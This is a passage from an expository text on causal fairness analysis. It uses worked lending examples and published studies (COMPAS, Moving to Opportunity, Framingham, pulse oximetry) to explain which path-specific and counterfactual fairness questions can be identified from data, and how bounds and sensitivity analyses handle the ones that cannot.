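Here is an invented example with one round of lending, in which group membership directly affects only the starting score. A good score has probability 0.7 in the advantaged group and 0.4 in the disadvantaged group. The lender gives loans to everyone with a good score and nobody else. A trial with randomly assigned loans has established the chance of later success, such as keeping a business open for five years:

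| | Loan | No loan |
|---|---|---|
| Good score | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bad score | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the disadvantaged group, the success rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. The auditor wants to know what this rate would be if the lender based each member's decision on the score they would have had in the advantaged group, while their actual score stayed the same. This isolates the route A → X → T → Y and excludes A → X → Y, so the score X is a recanting witness.

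Let X(0) and X(1) be a person's scores as a member of the disadvantaged and advantaged groups. If the noise terms behind scores and success are independent, the answer is

Σ P(X(0)=x, X(1)=x′) E[Y | X=x, T=π(x′)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of scores and π(x′) is the decision for a score of x′. The trial supplies the second factor. The first is the share of people with each pair of scores, and the records show only that 40% would have a good score in one group and 70% in the other. Many sets of shares fit those two figures:

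| Score in disadvantaged group | Score in advantaged group | Decision received | Chance of success | Share if the advantage never lowers a score | Share if the scores are unrelated | Share if the overlap is as small as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Loan | 0.9 | 40% | 28% | 10% |
| Good | Bad | Refusal | 0.5 | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Bad | Good | Loan | 0.4 | 30% | 42% | 60% |
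| Bad | Bad | Refusal | 0.3 | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| Overall success | | | | 0.57 | 0.534 | 0.48 |

The answer could be from 0.48 to 0.57. Since the actual success rate is 0.54, the auditor can't tell whether the advantaged group's decisions would help or harm the disadvantaged group. Giving a loan to someone with a bad score raises their chance of success by 10 percentage points, but denying one to someone with a good score lowers it by 40. The overall effect is negative if more than a quarter of the disadvantaged group's good scorers would have had bad scores in the advantaged group.

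Belonging to the advantaged group could lower some people's scores. For example, some members of the disadvantaged group might have good scores because of a community savings club that accepts only members of that group. The auditor may consider such cases rare, but would have to base that judgement on knowledge of how people get their scores, because all three columns predict the same records.

An experiment could not settle the question either. If researchers could assign people to groups at birth, they could estimate the figures of 0.7 and 0.4 as precisely as they liked. But each person would grow up in only one group and have only one score, so the experiment would not show how a person's two possible scores are related.

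A similar question about a real policy has a definite answer. The lender could raise the disadvantaged group's approval rate to 70% by also lending to a random half of its bad scorers, which requires only actual scores. The success rate would then be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.57.

### Two models with the same experimental results

Avin and colleagues proved their result with a pair of models that agree on every experiment but give different answers. The models use abstract variables, which translate easily into lending. There are three equally common kinds of people, and the models disagree about their scores:

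| Kind of person | Model 1, group 0 | Model 1, group 1 | Model 2, group 0 | Model 2, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bad | Good | Good | Good |
| Second | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Third | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

In both models, two thirds of people would have a good score if they were in group 0, and one third would if they were in group 1. Loans again go to people with good scores. A person succeeds if they have a good score or a loan, and otherwise succeeds or fails on the toss of a coin. The models therefore predict the same result for any experiment that sets people's group, score or loan.

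Now suppose each person keeps their score from one group and receives the decision from the other. In model 1, everyone has a good score in exactly one group, so everyone has either a good score or a loan and succeeds. In model 2, the third kind of person has neither, and half of these people fail, so the success rate is 5/6.

This proof allows the functions to take any form. Avin and colleagues point out that path-specific effects are identifiable in linear models even when the graph contains a kite. With linear equations, the effect along a route is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, so it can be calculated without knowing a person's two possible scores. But a lender's threshold is not linear, so even an accurate linear model of credit scores would not solve the problem if the question included a route through the decision.

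### Hidden common causes

Hidden confounders can make even a question that divides A's effect by the first arrow on each path impossible to answer from the data and graph. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) extends the criterion to graphs with hidden common causes and several rounds of treatment. It groups variables into "districts". Two variables belong to the same district if they share a hidden cause, or if a chain of hidden causes connects them through other variables.

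A district is recanting if A has an arrow into it that begins a chosen route to the outcome and an arrow into it that begins an excluded route. These arrows can enter the district at different variables. A recanting witness is the special case where a single arrow begins both routes. Shpitser proved that experiments can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting district. If there is none, ordinary records can also determine the effect whenever they can identify the total effect.

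His example concerns HIV patients who take antiretroviral drugs over two months. Side effects can make them miss doses, and their general health, which nobody records, affects both side effects and survival. A doctor wants to know how much of the drugs' effect on survival comes through adherence, or taking them as prescribed. General health puts side effects and survival in the same district, but adherence is outside it, so the effect through adherence is identifiable.

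Small changes to the graph would make the effect unidentifiable. This would happen if a hidden cause also connected the second month's adherence to that district, or if the first month's adherence influenced the second month's side effects and the doctor excluded that route. The second change is ordinary feedback and adds no hidden confounder, but it turns the first month's adherence into a recanting witness.

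In lending, suppose an unrecorded chronic illness lowers a person's credit score year after year. Because the scores share this unrecorded cause, they form a single district. An auditor who wants to separate the effect of an unequal start from the effect of later unequal treatment by employers has to change group membership A on the arrow into the first score but not on the arrows into later scores. All of these arrows enter the same district, so the auditor cannot identify the two effects separately. The total effect of group membership on later scores may still be identifiable, provided that nothing unrecorded influences both group membership and those scores.

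However, the auditor can still isolate the effect of the lender's direct use of group membership if the lender's rule depends only on recorded information. The decisions then share no hidden cause with the scores, and each decision is in its own district. If a loan officer acted on private knowledge about applicants' health, health would be a hidden cause of both the decisions and the scores, and this effect would be unidentifiable too.

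### An assumption behind the questions that survive

If the noise terms are independent, the formula for A's three arrows gives a definite answer, but no experiment can fully confirm their independence. The difficulty arises even in the college admissions example, which involves no feedback. To calculate the direct effect of sex, the analyst considers a woman who applies to the department she actually chose but whom that department treats as a man. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, explain that neither experiments nor observational records provide information about outcomes that combine two such incompatible conditions.

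The usual solution is to assume "cross-world independence", which in this example means that the department an applicant would choose as a woman gives no information about whether a given department would admit her as a man. A structural causal model with independent noise terms implies this assumption. Steen and Vansteelandt regard this as a sign of how restrictive such models are, because no randomised experiment can verify the assumption. Some researchers prefer weaker causal models that make assumptions only about what happens within a single hypothetical world.

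*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates these questions so that future trials could test the answers. It splits a treatment into components, each of which an experimenter might change independently. For a direct effect of sex on admission, for instance, one component could be the sex stated on the application, which researchers could alter without affecting the applicant's choice of department. The paper proves that this approach and the older one are closely connected in structural causal models unless there is a recanting witness. In the lending example, the score is such a witness because it influences both the loan and later success, so splitting group membership into components would not separate the two routes.

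### Questions about people whose outcome is known

Other counterfactual questions are unidentifiable even though they include every route. One is the earlier question of whether a low scorer who received a loan and fell behind on her debts would have kept up with them if she had been refused. It is unidentifiable because it combines her actual outcome with the outcome she would have had under a different decision.

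Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, trace such failures to the "w graph". It shows the actual and hypothetical versions of a cause and its effect side by side, joined by the noise term they share:

T → Y ← U_Y → Y′ ← T′

Here T and Y are the actual loan and its outcome, while T′ and Y′ are the hypothetical refusal and its outcome. If we draw the causes and the noise term above the outcomes, the arrows form a W. The actual outcome gives some information about U_Y, which in turn gives information about the hypothetical outcome. How much it gives depends on the function f_Y, which the graph doesn't specify.

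Wu and colleagues distinguish this from two other patterns. In the kite graph, a question about selected routes can be unanswerable even when it concerns a whole population. In the bow graph, a hidden factor influences both a cause and its effect, which can make even the total effect unidentifiable.

A fairness question can involve all three patterns at once. Wu and colleagues simulated a system with a hidden common cause and studied an effect along selected routes for four groups of people, defined by their recorded features. For each group, they calculated the tightest range that the data allowed for the effect, which could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Every range was 1 unit wide and included zero. In one group, the true effect was 0.15 and the range was −0.45 to 0.55.

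### Counterfactual fairness is not identifiable

Counterfactual fairness has the same problem, because it depends on a person's recorded features, many of which are effects of group membership. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) show that, in the graphs they study, the average effects of group membership are identifiable for the whole population, for one group, and for people who share background features that group membership does not affect. These effects are generally unidentifiable once the question also specifies the outcome or a feature that group membership does affect, such as a credit score. Effects for a single person are unidentifiable too.

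They conclude that the measures behind counterfactual fairness are "never computable from observational data and the causal diagram", even if the diagram is complete and has no hidden confounders. The result assumes that group membership affects the decision through at least one other variable. It also has degenerate exceptions, such as when no causal path leads from group membership to the decision. The effect is then zero, which the auditor can know without data.

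In the lending example with good and bad scores, the lender refuses 60% of the disadvantaged group. Between half and all of these applicants would have received a loan had they been in the advantaged group. The auditor can therefore be sure that the rule is not counterfactually fair, but cannot tell exactly how unfair it is.

Now suppose that 40% of people would have a good score in either group. The lender approves the same share of each group, and nothing in the records suggests unfairness. If each person would have the same score in both groups, the rule is counterfactually fair. But if group membership raises some people's scores and lowers an equal number of others', up to two thirds of the refused applicants would have received a loan in the other group. The records are consistent with both cases, so an auditor who sees equal rates and leaves out the arrow from group to score is assuming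 the first case.

Plečko and Bareinboim construct two models of a startup's salaries that disagree about particular employees. In the first model, with X = 1 for men and X = 0 for women, performance W and salary Y follow these equations:

W = −X + U_W
Y = X + W + U_Y

The noise terms are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. Women perform better by 1 unit on average, but the company pays men 1 unit more for the same performance. The two effects cancel for each person, so every employee would have earned the same salary if they had been the other sex. Salaries are therefore counterfactually fair, even though the company discriminates directly against women.

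The second model changes only the equation for men's performance, from −1 + U_W to −1 − U_W. U_W follows a bell curve centred on zero, so changing its sign leaves the distribution of men's performance unchanged. The two models have the same graph and predict the same records. They also predict the same results for every experiment, because the effects of all interventions can be identified from the records when the noise terms are independent.

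A woman with U_W = 1.5 and U_Y = 0 has a performance of 1.5 and a salary of 1.5. In the first model, her performance as a man would have been 0.5 and her salary still 1.5, so her sex made no difference to her pay. In the second model, her performance as a man would have been −2.5 and her salary −1.5, which is 3 units less than she earns. (The scale is standardised, so a negative value only means a low one.) A woman with U_W = −1.5 would instead have earned 3 units more as a man. These gains and losses cancel out across the workforce, so they do not show up in average salaries.

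The second model is an extreme case, and it is hard to believe because it implies that the best-performing women would have been among the worst-performing men. But the records would be the same for any correlation between the noise in a person's performance as a woman and the noise in their performance as a man, from 1 in the first model to −1 in the second. Two auditors could therefore agree about the data and the graph and still disagree about whether this woman's pay was fair to her.

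Kusner and colleagues deal with this by requiring a complete causal model before anyone applies their criterion. Plečko and Bareinboim object that this takes far more knowledge than drawing a graph, including knowledge of decision-makers' intentions or companies' internal systems. The objection is weaker when a lender audits its own algorithm, since the lender knows exactly how it makes decisions. But the lender still has to know how an applicant's credit score would have developed if the applicant had belonged to another group, which no company has on file.

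### Choosing a noise function for yes-or-no outcomes

Analysts can obtain a definite answer by choosing a noise function. A simulation always contains one, even if it was not built to study counterfactuals. In the lending simulation of Creager and colleagues, an applicant repays if a random number U_Y between 0 and 1 exceeds 1 minus her probability of repaying. Suppose this probability is 65% for people with her score in her own group and 85% for people with that score in the other group, and that she defaults. Would she have repaid if lenders and employers had treated her as a member of the other group and her score had been the same?

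With the simulation's function, her default means that U_Y was at most 0.35. She would have repaid in the other group if U_Y was above 0.15, so the chance that she would have repaid is 0.20/0.35 = 57%. If the programmer had instead drawn separate random numbers for the two groups, her default would give no information about the other outcome, and the chance would be 85%. If the programmer had made people in the other group repay when U_Y is below 0.85, she would certainly have repaid.

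All three versions produce the same repayment rates, profits and average scores under any lending policy. The choice among them therefore had no effect on the simulation's conclusions about demographic parity or the credit bureau's score floor. It would only affect answers to questions about what a particular applicant would have done.

Wu and colleagues describe the possible functions by sorting people into kinds. When the cause and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, there are only four kinds: people who would repay in either group, people who would repay in neither, people who would repay only in the first, and people who would repay only in the second. A model of repayment needs the share of each kind. The shares must add up to one and match the two repayment rates in the records, which leaves one number undetermined. That number can vary only within limits, which is why the answer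 in the example lies between 57% and 100%.

The data leave more undetermined as the number of possible outcomes grows. If a credit score had ten possible values, there would be 100 combinations of the scores a person would have in two groups. Knowing the score distribution in each group would still leave 81 degrees of freedom in the probabilities of those combinations.

For ordered outcomes such as credit scores, an analyst might assume that people keep their rank, as in the percentile-matching method. Other outcomes have no natural order. Suppose a job centre sends people to retail, construction or care work, and group membership affects where they go. A person sent to construction has no obvious percentile to preserve, so the analyst needs a different assumption to say where she would have gone as a member of the other group. Software that returns a single answer has such an assumption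 built in, and data on more people would not show whether that assumption is right.

### What each kind of question needs

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, examined nineteen causal definitions of fairness and warned that a definition may suit a situation and still be unusable there because it is unidentifiable. Wu and Wang sort causal questions by whether they concern outcomes under each condition separately, how outcomes go together across conditions, or what would happen to one particular person. Applied to repeated lending decisions, with the distinctions between routes added, their scheme gives the following table:

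| Question | Example | What the answer needs | Can experiments settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do approval rates differ between groups? | Records | No experiment needed |
| Effect of a policy | What would each group's average score be under a new rule? | Records with overlap and no hidden confounding, or a trial of the rule | Yes |
| Total effect of group membership | How much does group membership change later scores on average? | Records and a graph that identifies the effect | Yes, if researchers could assign group membership |
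| Effect divided by A's first arrow | How much of the gap comes from the lender treating equal scores differently? | An identifiable total effect, no recanting district and independence across hypothetical worlds | Only if cross-world independence holds |
| Effect divided after a shared state | How much of the gap comes from low scores leading to refusals, apart from their other effects? | How each person's possible states go together | Not in general |
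| Counterfactual for people with known features or outcomes | What share of refused applicants would have received a loan in the other group? | How each person's possible features or outcomes go together | Not in general |
| Counterfactual for one person | Would this applicant have received a loan in the other group? | The functions in the model and enough information about her noise terms | Not in general |

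## Assumptions, bounds and replacement questions

When an auditor cannot answer a counterfactual question from the records and the graph, they can make more assumptions about people, report the range of answers consistent with the records, or ask a different question.

### Noise assumptions as claims about people

The two methods for counterfactually fair decisions over time both make further assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume additive noise. Zhang and colleagues assume strict monotonicity, meaning that each part of a person's state always rises with a single noise variable. Suppose two applicants from the same group started with the same score and received the same decision, and one is now 5 points ahead. Under additivity, she would also be 5 points ahead if both had belonged to the other group. Under monotonicity, she would still be ahead, but the gap could be any size.

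Monotonicity therefore means that a person's rank would stay the same if their group changed. This rank is their place among comparable people in one round, so the overall order can still change. Suppose next year's score keeps 80% of this year's score in group 0 but only 40% in group 1, and members of group 1 start 10 points higher. Two members of group 0 start at 60 and 50, with noise terms of −3 and +3 the next year, and end at 45 and 43. In group 1 they would have started at 70 and 60 and ended at 25 and 27. Their order would be reversed, although the assumption holds in every round.

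Records can refute additivity but not confirm it. Additivity implies that scores vary around their prediction by the same amount in both groups, so a difference in spread would refute it, but equal spreads would not confirm it, as the earlier salary example showed. Monotonicity is even harder to refute, because an analyst can always match two continuous distributions percentile by percentile. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a test might be possible if the analyst can say what the noise represents and estimate it from the data, but add that this may require further modelling assumptions.

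Justifying monotonicity requires knowledge of the subject. Zhang and colleagues find it plausible when the state is a patient's reported pain and the noise is the pain they feel, since more pain leads to a higher report in any group. It is less plausible when the noise represents something that helps one group and hurts the other. For example, living near many relatives might raise credit scores in a group whose relatives lend money and lower them in a group whose relatives borrow it.

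Ranks can also change when there are several influences, even if each works in the same direction in both groups. Suppose that in group 0, where few people have sick pay, illness lowers a person's score by 10 points and losing a job lowers it by 5, while in group 1 illness lowers it by 2 and losing a job by 10. Someone who fell ill then ranks below someone who lost a job in group 0 but above them in group 1, so no single noise variable can represent both illness and job loss.

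The assumption also favours one end of the possible answers. In the example with good and bad scores, the success rate under the advantaged group's decisions could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.57. Keeping ranks fixed means that nobody with a good score in the disadvantaged group would have had a bad one in the advantaged group, which gives 0.57. (A score with only two values cannot rise strictly with continuous noise, so this is the weaker version in which it never falls.)

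If a lender approves everyone above a threshold on one score, assuming that each person would keep the same percentile rank in the other group always gives the smallest share of people whose decision depends on their group. With group approval rates of 40% and 70%, that share is 30%, but the lender's records are consistent with anything up to 90%. An audit based on percentile matching makes this assumption, so it would report the least counterfactual unfairness consistent with the records for that round.

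### Bounds as an optimisation problem

An auditor who doesn't want to assume fixed ranks can search all the models that fit the records and report the lowest and highest answers. Wu and colleagues do this by sorting people into kinds, as described earlier. When the recorded variables take only a few values, each kind follows one of a limited number of rules for turning causes into an effect. A response-function variable, an idea from Balke and Pearl (1994), indicates which rule a person follows, so its distribution contains everything about the noise that matters.

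In the two-score example, there are four kinds of people, and the unknowns are their shares. Let g be the share with a good score in the disadvantaged group and a bad one in the advantaged group. The recorded rates of 40% and 70% then fix the other three shares:

Good in both: 0.4 − g
Bad, then good: 0.3 + g
Bad in both: 0.3 − g

Multiplying each share by its chance of success and adding up gives 0.57 − 0.3g. No share can be negative, so g lies between 0 and 0.3, and the answer between 0.48 and 0.57. With more variables there are more unknown shares, but the constraints and the answer are still sums of shares multiplied by known numbers, so standard linear programming software can find the smallest and largest possible answers. These bounds are as tight as the data and graph allow.

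This form also lets an auditor use partial knowledge. If she is confident that at most 5% of people would have lost a good score by belonging to the advantaged group, the range narrows to between 0.555 and 0.57. The actual success rate is 0.54, so she could conclude that the advantaged group's decisions would help, without assuming that ranks never change. The conclusion would hold as long as this share, g, is below 10%.

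The bounds of Wu and colleagues were a full unit wide when a hidden cause influenced everything, but much narrower without one. In simulated data with independent noise, their bounds on one path-specific effect were 0.177 and 0.184, compared with −0.261 and 0.266 from an earlier method. They also calculated bounds on counterfactual effects for eight groups in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, and counted an effect of less than 0.1 in either direction as fair. The bounds were entirely above 0.1 for four groups and entirely within the fair range for one, while the other three groups could not be classified as fair or unfair.

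### A range for the COMPAS risk score

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) studies COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers used a search algorithm to propose causal graphs that fitted the data, then chose among them using background knowledge. They drew thousands of models at random from those consistent with the chosen graph and the records, calculated the fairness measure in each, and reported the middle 95% of the results.

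All the variables had two values, and a score above 5 out of 10 counted as high. The table shows how much the probability of a high score would change for people with a given record if their age or sex were different, which is the comparison behind counterfactual fairness:

| Change | Current charge | Prior offences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 to over 30 | Misdemeanour | More than 2 | 0.029 to 0.367 |
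| Under 30 to over 30 | Felony | More than 2 | 0.012 to 0.254 |
| Female to male | Misdemeanour | 2 or fewer | 0.079 to 0.474 |
| Female to male | Felony | 2 or fewer | −0.063 to 0.310 |
| Female to male | Misdemeanour | More than 2 | −0.356 to 0.066 |
| Female to male | Felony | More than 2 | −0.408 to −0.020 |

The intervals are between 0.24 and 0.42 wide, so most of them show, at best, the direction of an effect. The age results are less reliable than they appear in the table, because the sampling did not converge for people with two or fewer prior offences.

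For race, the paper reports a narrow interval of 0.235 to 0.277 for the "spurious effect", meaning the disparity that does not come from any causal path. Rho and colleagues describe this as the rise in the probability of a high score if a defendant of another race had been African-American. That reading contradicts their graph, which has no causal path from race to the score, so changing a defendant's race would not change the score. Without such a path, the spurious effect is the recorded difference between the groups, 0.254, and the interval reflects only sampling error. The finding that COMPAS is counterfactually fair by race depends entirely on the assumption that no such path exists.

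A 95% interval of this kind also differs from a pair of bounds because it depends on how likely the analyst thought each model beforehand, which is all that separates models that fit the records equally well. If the auditor in the two-score example considered every value of g equally likely, the interval would be 0.482 to 0.568, almost the whole range. If she considered small values of g much more likely, the interval would be narrower, and more data would not correct her if she were wrong. Rho and colleagues note that the lowest and highest sampled values can approximate the true bounds.

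### How many people a cause makes worse off

Bounds can also describe how many people lose out along each route. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, count a person as harmed if a treatment makes their outcome worse than it would otherwise have been. If M is an intermediate variable, the shares harmed directly and indirectly are

Direct: P(Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0)))
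Indirect: P(Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0)))

The shares of people harmed directly and indirectly need not add up to the share harmed overall. If half the population loses directly and gains the same amount indirectly, and the other half does the reverse, each route harms 50% of people but the treatment as a whole harms nobody.

The bounds depend only on the distribution of each outcome. In the first loan example, a loan harms between 20% and 60% of low scorers. Recorded features can narrow this range. Suppose half the low scorers have jobs, and a loan lowers the chance of staying free of overdue debt from 90% to 80% for them and from 30% to zero for the rest. A loan then harms between 10% and 20% of the employed and exactly 30% of the others, or between 20% and 25% of all low scorers. Yan and colleagues calculate bounds for each set of features and average them in this way.

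They applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. The outcome was adults' psychological distress, and the intermediate variable was their exposure to neighbourhood poverty.

| Route | Estimated share harmed | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.319 to 0.459 | 0.274 to 0.542 |
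| Through neighbourhood poverty | 0.042 to 0.935 | 0.000 to 0.969 |
| Total | 0.337 to 0.482 | 0.310 to 0.517 |

On these estimates, the offer worsened the mental health of at least 27% of adults through channels other than neighbourhood poverty, although its average effect was favourable. This figure includes any decline, however small. Separating the effect through neighbourhood poverty from the effect through other channels also assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both where families lived and their distress. Offering vouchers at random does not guarantee this.

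Yan and colleagues distinguish harm from fairness because harm compares a person's outcomes with and without a treatment, while most fairness measures compare groups. But an auditor could treat group membership as the treatment, and the earlier range for refused applicants who would have received a loan in the other group is a bound on harm in this sense.

### Bounds over many rounds

None of these three applications involves repeated decisions, and the number of cases their methods must consider grows quickly with the number of rounds. In a Fair-MDP with two possible values for each variable, each score after the first has three direct causes: the group, the previous score and the previous decision. These have eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for the score. If an unrecorded illness affects three such scores, the analyst must consider about 16.8 million combinations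 of their rules. Wu and colleagues point out that only the variables responsible for the problem need this treatment, but with feedback there is a recanting witness in every round.

The method of Rho and colleagues gives each hidden cause a limited number of states, which avoids listing the rules. A hidden cause connecting four two-valued variables needs at most 17 states. Ten rounds of the Fair-MDP have 22 variables, and by the same formula a hidden cause connecting all the scores could need about 4.2 million states.

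The ranges can also widen with each round. Suppose the unidentified effect in each round lies between −2 and +3 points, and 80% of any effect carries over to the next round. The range is 5 points wide after one round, 9 after two and almost 17 after five. Its width approaches 25 points, and it always includes zero, so following people for longer would never show whether the effect is positive or negative.

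### Letting an assumption fail by a set amount

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between making a firm assumption and reporting the widest possible range of answers. The analyst allows an assumption to fail by a set amount and calculates how much the answer changes. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, keep the assumption of additive noise but let hidden confounding correlate the noise terms, and calculate how much a supposedly fair predictor could change. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds on several causal fairness measures and train predictors with a guaranteed limit on their unfairness, which holds only if the hidden confounding is no stronger than the analyst assumed.

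A newer method tests cross-world independence, the assumption that no experiment can check. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (Ou, He and Nabi, 2026) adapts a technique for a single treatment to studies with several treatments. The single-treatment version is easy to apply to the college example, where the direct effect of sex on admission was 5 percentage points.

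Suppose that cross-world independence fails and that, if a department treated women as it treats men, the women who chose it would be 10 percentage points less likely to get in than those who did not. The admission rate under men's treatment would then fall from 65% to 58% among women who chose the easier department, and from 25% to 22% among those who chose the harder one. The average would be 32.8% instead of 37%, leaving a direct effect of only 0.8 points. If the gap were 12 points instead of 10, the direct effect would disappear. The university's critics and defenders could then argue about whether a gap of that size is believable, which is a more concrete question than whether the assumption holds exactly.

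The version for repeated treatments covers only some of the cross-world assumptions, and it requires the variables whose treatment differs from the outcome's to be discrete.

### Drawing the intermediate variable at random

Interventional effects answer a different question, one that does not require the missing information about how a person's two possible scores are related. The analyst draws a score at random from the other group's distribution instead of asking which score the person would have had in that group.

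In the two-score example, this amounts to a lottery. If the lender based each decision in the disadvantaged group on a score drawn from the advantaged group, it would approve 70% of people regardless of their real scores, and 53.4% would succeed. With scores drawn from their own group, it would approve 40%, and 46.8% would succeed. The interventional effect is therefore a gain of 6.6 percentage points. The original question was how much the success rate would change from its actual value of 54%, and that change lies between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 3. The interventional effect has a definite value, but it falls outside that range, so it cannot be used to estimate the original change.

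The lottery does worse than the lender's real rule because it ignores who benefits from a loan. For the same reason, interventional effects generally do not add up to the total effect (Qian 2025, *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data*), so an auditor cannot use them to calculate what percentage of a gap came through the lender's decisions.

A more serious loss for fairness is the connection to actual people. Ou and colleagues cite a result by Miles (2023) that an interventional effect can exist even if the intermediate variable carries no effect for anyone. Suppose half of a group would have good scores only if they belonged to the other group, and would succeed with or without a loan. The other half would have bad scores in either group, and would succeed only with a loan. Changing anyone's group would not change their success through the lender's decision. But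 drawing scores at random from the other group would give loans to half of the people who need them, so an auditor would find an apparent effect of 25 percentage points even though no applicant could complain of it.

Separable effects, which are based on splitting a cause into components, are closer to something an experimenter could do. Changing only the sex stated on a job application would show whether employers react to it, but not whether the applicant would have had a different education as a member of the other sex. The result would therefore not settle a rejected applicant's complaint about her whole history.

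### Changing one decision at a time

Long records create a further problem because they have more possible histories than any dataset could cover. In HeartSteps, a trial of an app that encourages walking, researchers decided at random, five times a day for 42 days, whether to send each participant a suggestion. Each participant therefore had 210 decisions, with 2²¹⁰ possible sequences. Qian considers both interventional and ordinary path-specific effects impractical for such data and proposes a smaller question: if the app changed a single decision and followed its usual rule at all other times, how much of the effect on long-term activity would come through the steps taken in the next half hour?

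The answer expresses the effect of that one decision as the sum of two parts. One passes through the immediate response, and the other includes everything else, even effects on later responses. In HeartSteps, the part through immediate step counts became relatively more important as the trial went on.

For a lender, the corresponding question would be how one refusal affects a borrower's final score through next month's score. This question is about decisions rather than groups, because a borrower's race doesn't change from month to month. To connect it to fairness, the analyst could ask what would happen if the lender applied the other group's standard to a borrower for one decision. The answer might still miss the main harm if that harm comes from repeated refusals. For example, a business could survive any one refusal but fail after five in a row, and the effect of each single decision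 could then be close to zero.

### Path-specific effects with repeated treatments

Ou and colleagues keep the original path-specific question and accept its cross-world assumptions. Their method works only for sets of routes without a recanting witness. For each intermediate variable, the analyst chooses which treatment history it responds to, and all later variables use that same version. This extends the rule about dividing an effect by its first arrow to time-varying treatments.

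They studied how sustained smoking affects blood pressure, using 2,850 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. Smoking status came from four examinations, and the outcome was systolic blood pressure at the last of them. The analysis isolated the routes on which smoking first affects body mass index:

| Effect of sustained smoking, in mm Hg (95% interval) | Simple regression models | Flexible machine-learning models |
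|---|---|---|
| Total | −4.65 (−16.53 to 7.22) | 0.13 (−0.91 to 1.16) |
| Through body mass index | −1.82 (−3.18 to −0.47) | −0.65 (−1.19 to −0.12) |
| All other routes | −2.83 (−13.96 to 8.30) | 0.78 (−0.14 to 1.70) |

Both analyses found that smoking lowered blood pressure slightly through body mass index, but one estimate was almost three times the other. In simulations with 8,000 people, 95% intervals from simple models that left out important terms contained the true value only 88% of the time, compared with 94% for flexible models. The Framingham analysis excluded everyone who died or left before the final examination. Smoking may have caused some of those deaths, so the results describe a selected group of survivors. A lending study would have a similar problem if it dropped people whose businesses had failed.

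The method could separate the effects of repeated refusals on a borrower's savings from their effects on the credit file, if the lender had recorded both. It would be harder to apply to longer sequences of decisions, because four yes-or-no treatments have 16 possible histories and ten have 1,024. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that many histories may be rare in long studies.

### Pulse oximeters and ventilation

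In critical care, an analyst can pose a fairness question that involves no recanting witness. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, and it tends to overestimate oxygen in patients with dark skin, so a patient with dangerously low oxygen may appear safe. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, asked how this error affects invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube.

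The study's graph has arrows from race to oxygen readings, other medical measurements and the ventilation decision. The study compared outcomes for Black patients with those expected if the arrow from race to oxygen readings took the value for white patients while the other arrows from race kept the value for Black patients. It covered 37,222 intensive-care admissions in eICU, a database from many American hospitals, and 4,897 in MIMIC-IV, from one hospital in Boston.

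| Effect through oxygen readings | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation rate, percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of ventilation, hours | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

The oximeter readings made almost no difference to whether Black patients received ventilation, possibly because doctors consider much more than the oximeter when they decide whether to start it. But the readings were associated with longer ventilation, especially in Boston. An analysis that ignored the other medical measurements could exaggerate the disparity or even reverse its direction.

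The published intervals look too narrow, because a simple ventilation rate among 4,897 patients would have a margin of error of around one percentage point. The intervals come from 500 resamples of the data, and may describe the precision of the average over those resamples rather than the uncertainty about patients.

The 7.4 hours are also not a measure of the device's error, because real differences in patients' oxygen levels contribute to the effect. The model's oxygen readings include the more accurate blood test result as well as the oximeter's reading and the difference between the two. In both databases, however, Black patients had notably longer ventilation when the oximeter showed 90% to 95% and the blood test was 10 to 20 points lower, which is the pattern device error would produce.

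The graph also rules out a hidden cause shared by the oxygen readings and the other measurements, though an undiagnosed lung disease could easily be one. Such a cause would put both sets of measurements in a single recanting district, and the effect would no longer be identifiable. The study does not model feedback during a patient's stay either. It condenses all the measurements taken before ventilation into weighted averages, although a misleading reading in the morning could delay oxygen treatment and leave the patient sicker by the afternoon.

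## Where the graph comes from, and what it means for race or sex to be a cause

Every causal estimate depends on which arrows someone chose to include in its graph. Tang and colleagues point out that a graph in a fairness study may describe the actual world or an ideal world without discrimination. The designer of an ideal graph may leave out an arrow, such as one from sex to salary, because they object to the effect it represents. An analyst who applied that graph to actual records would miss the discrimination.

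A prediction also needs its own arrows in the graph, separate from those of the outcome it predicts. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a basketball player's sex influences their height, height determines position, and position determines points scored. A standard regression that predicts points from sex, height and position has a direct arrow from sex to the prediction, even though sex has no direct effect on points. An auditor who used the same arrows for the prediction and the points would not look for sex's direct effect on the prediction.

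### What data and dates can settle

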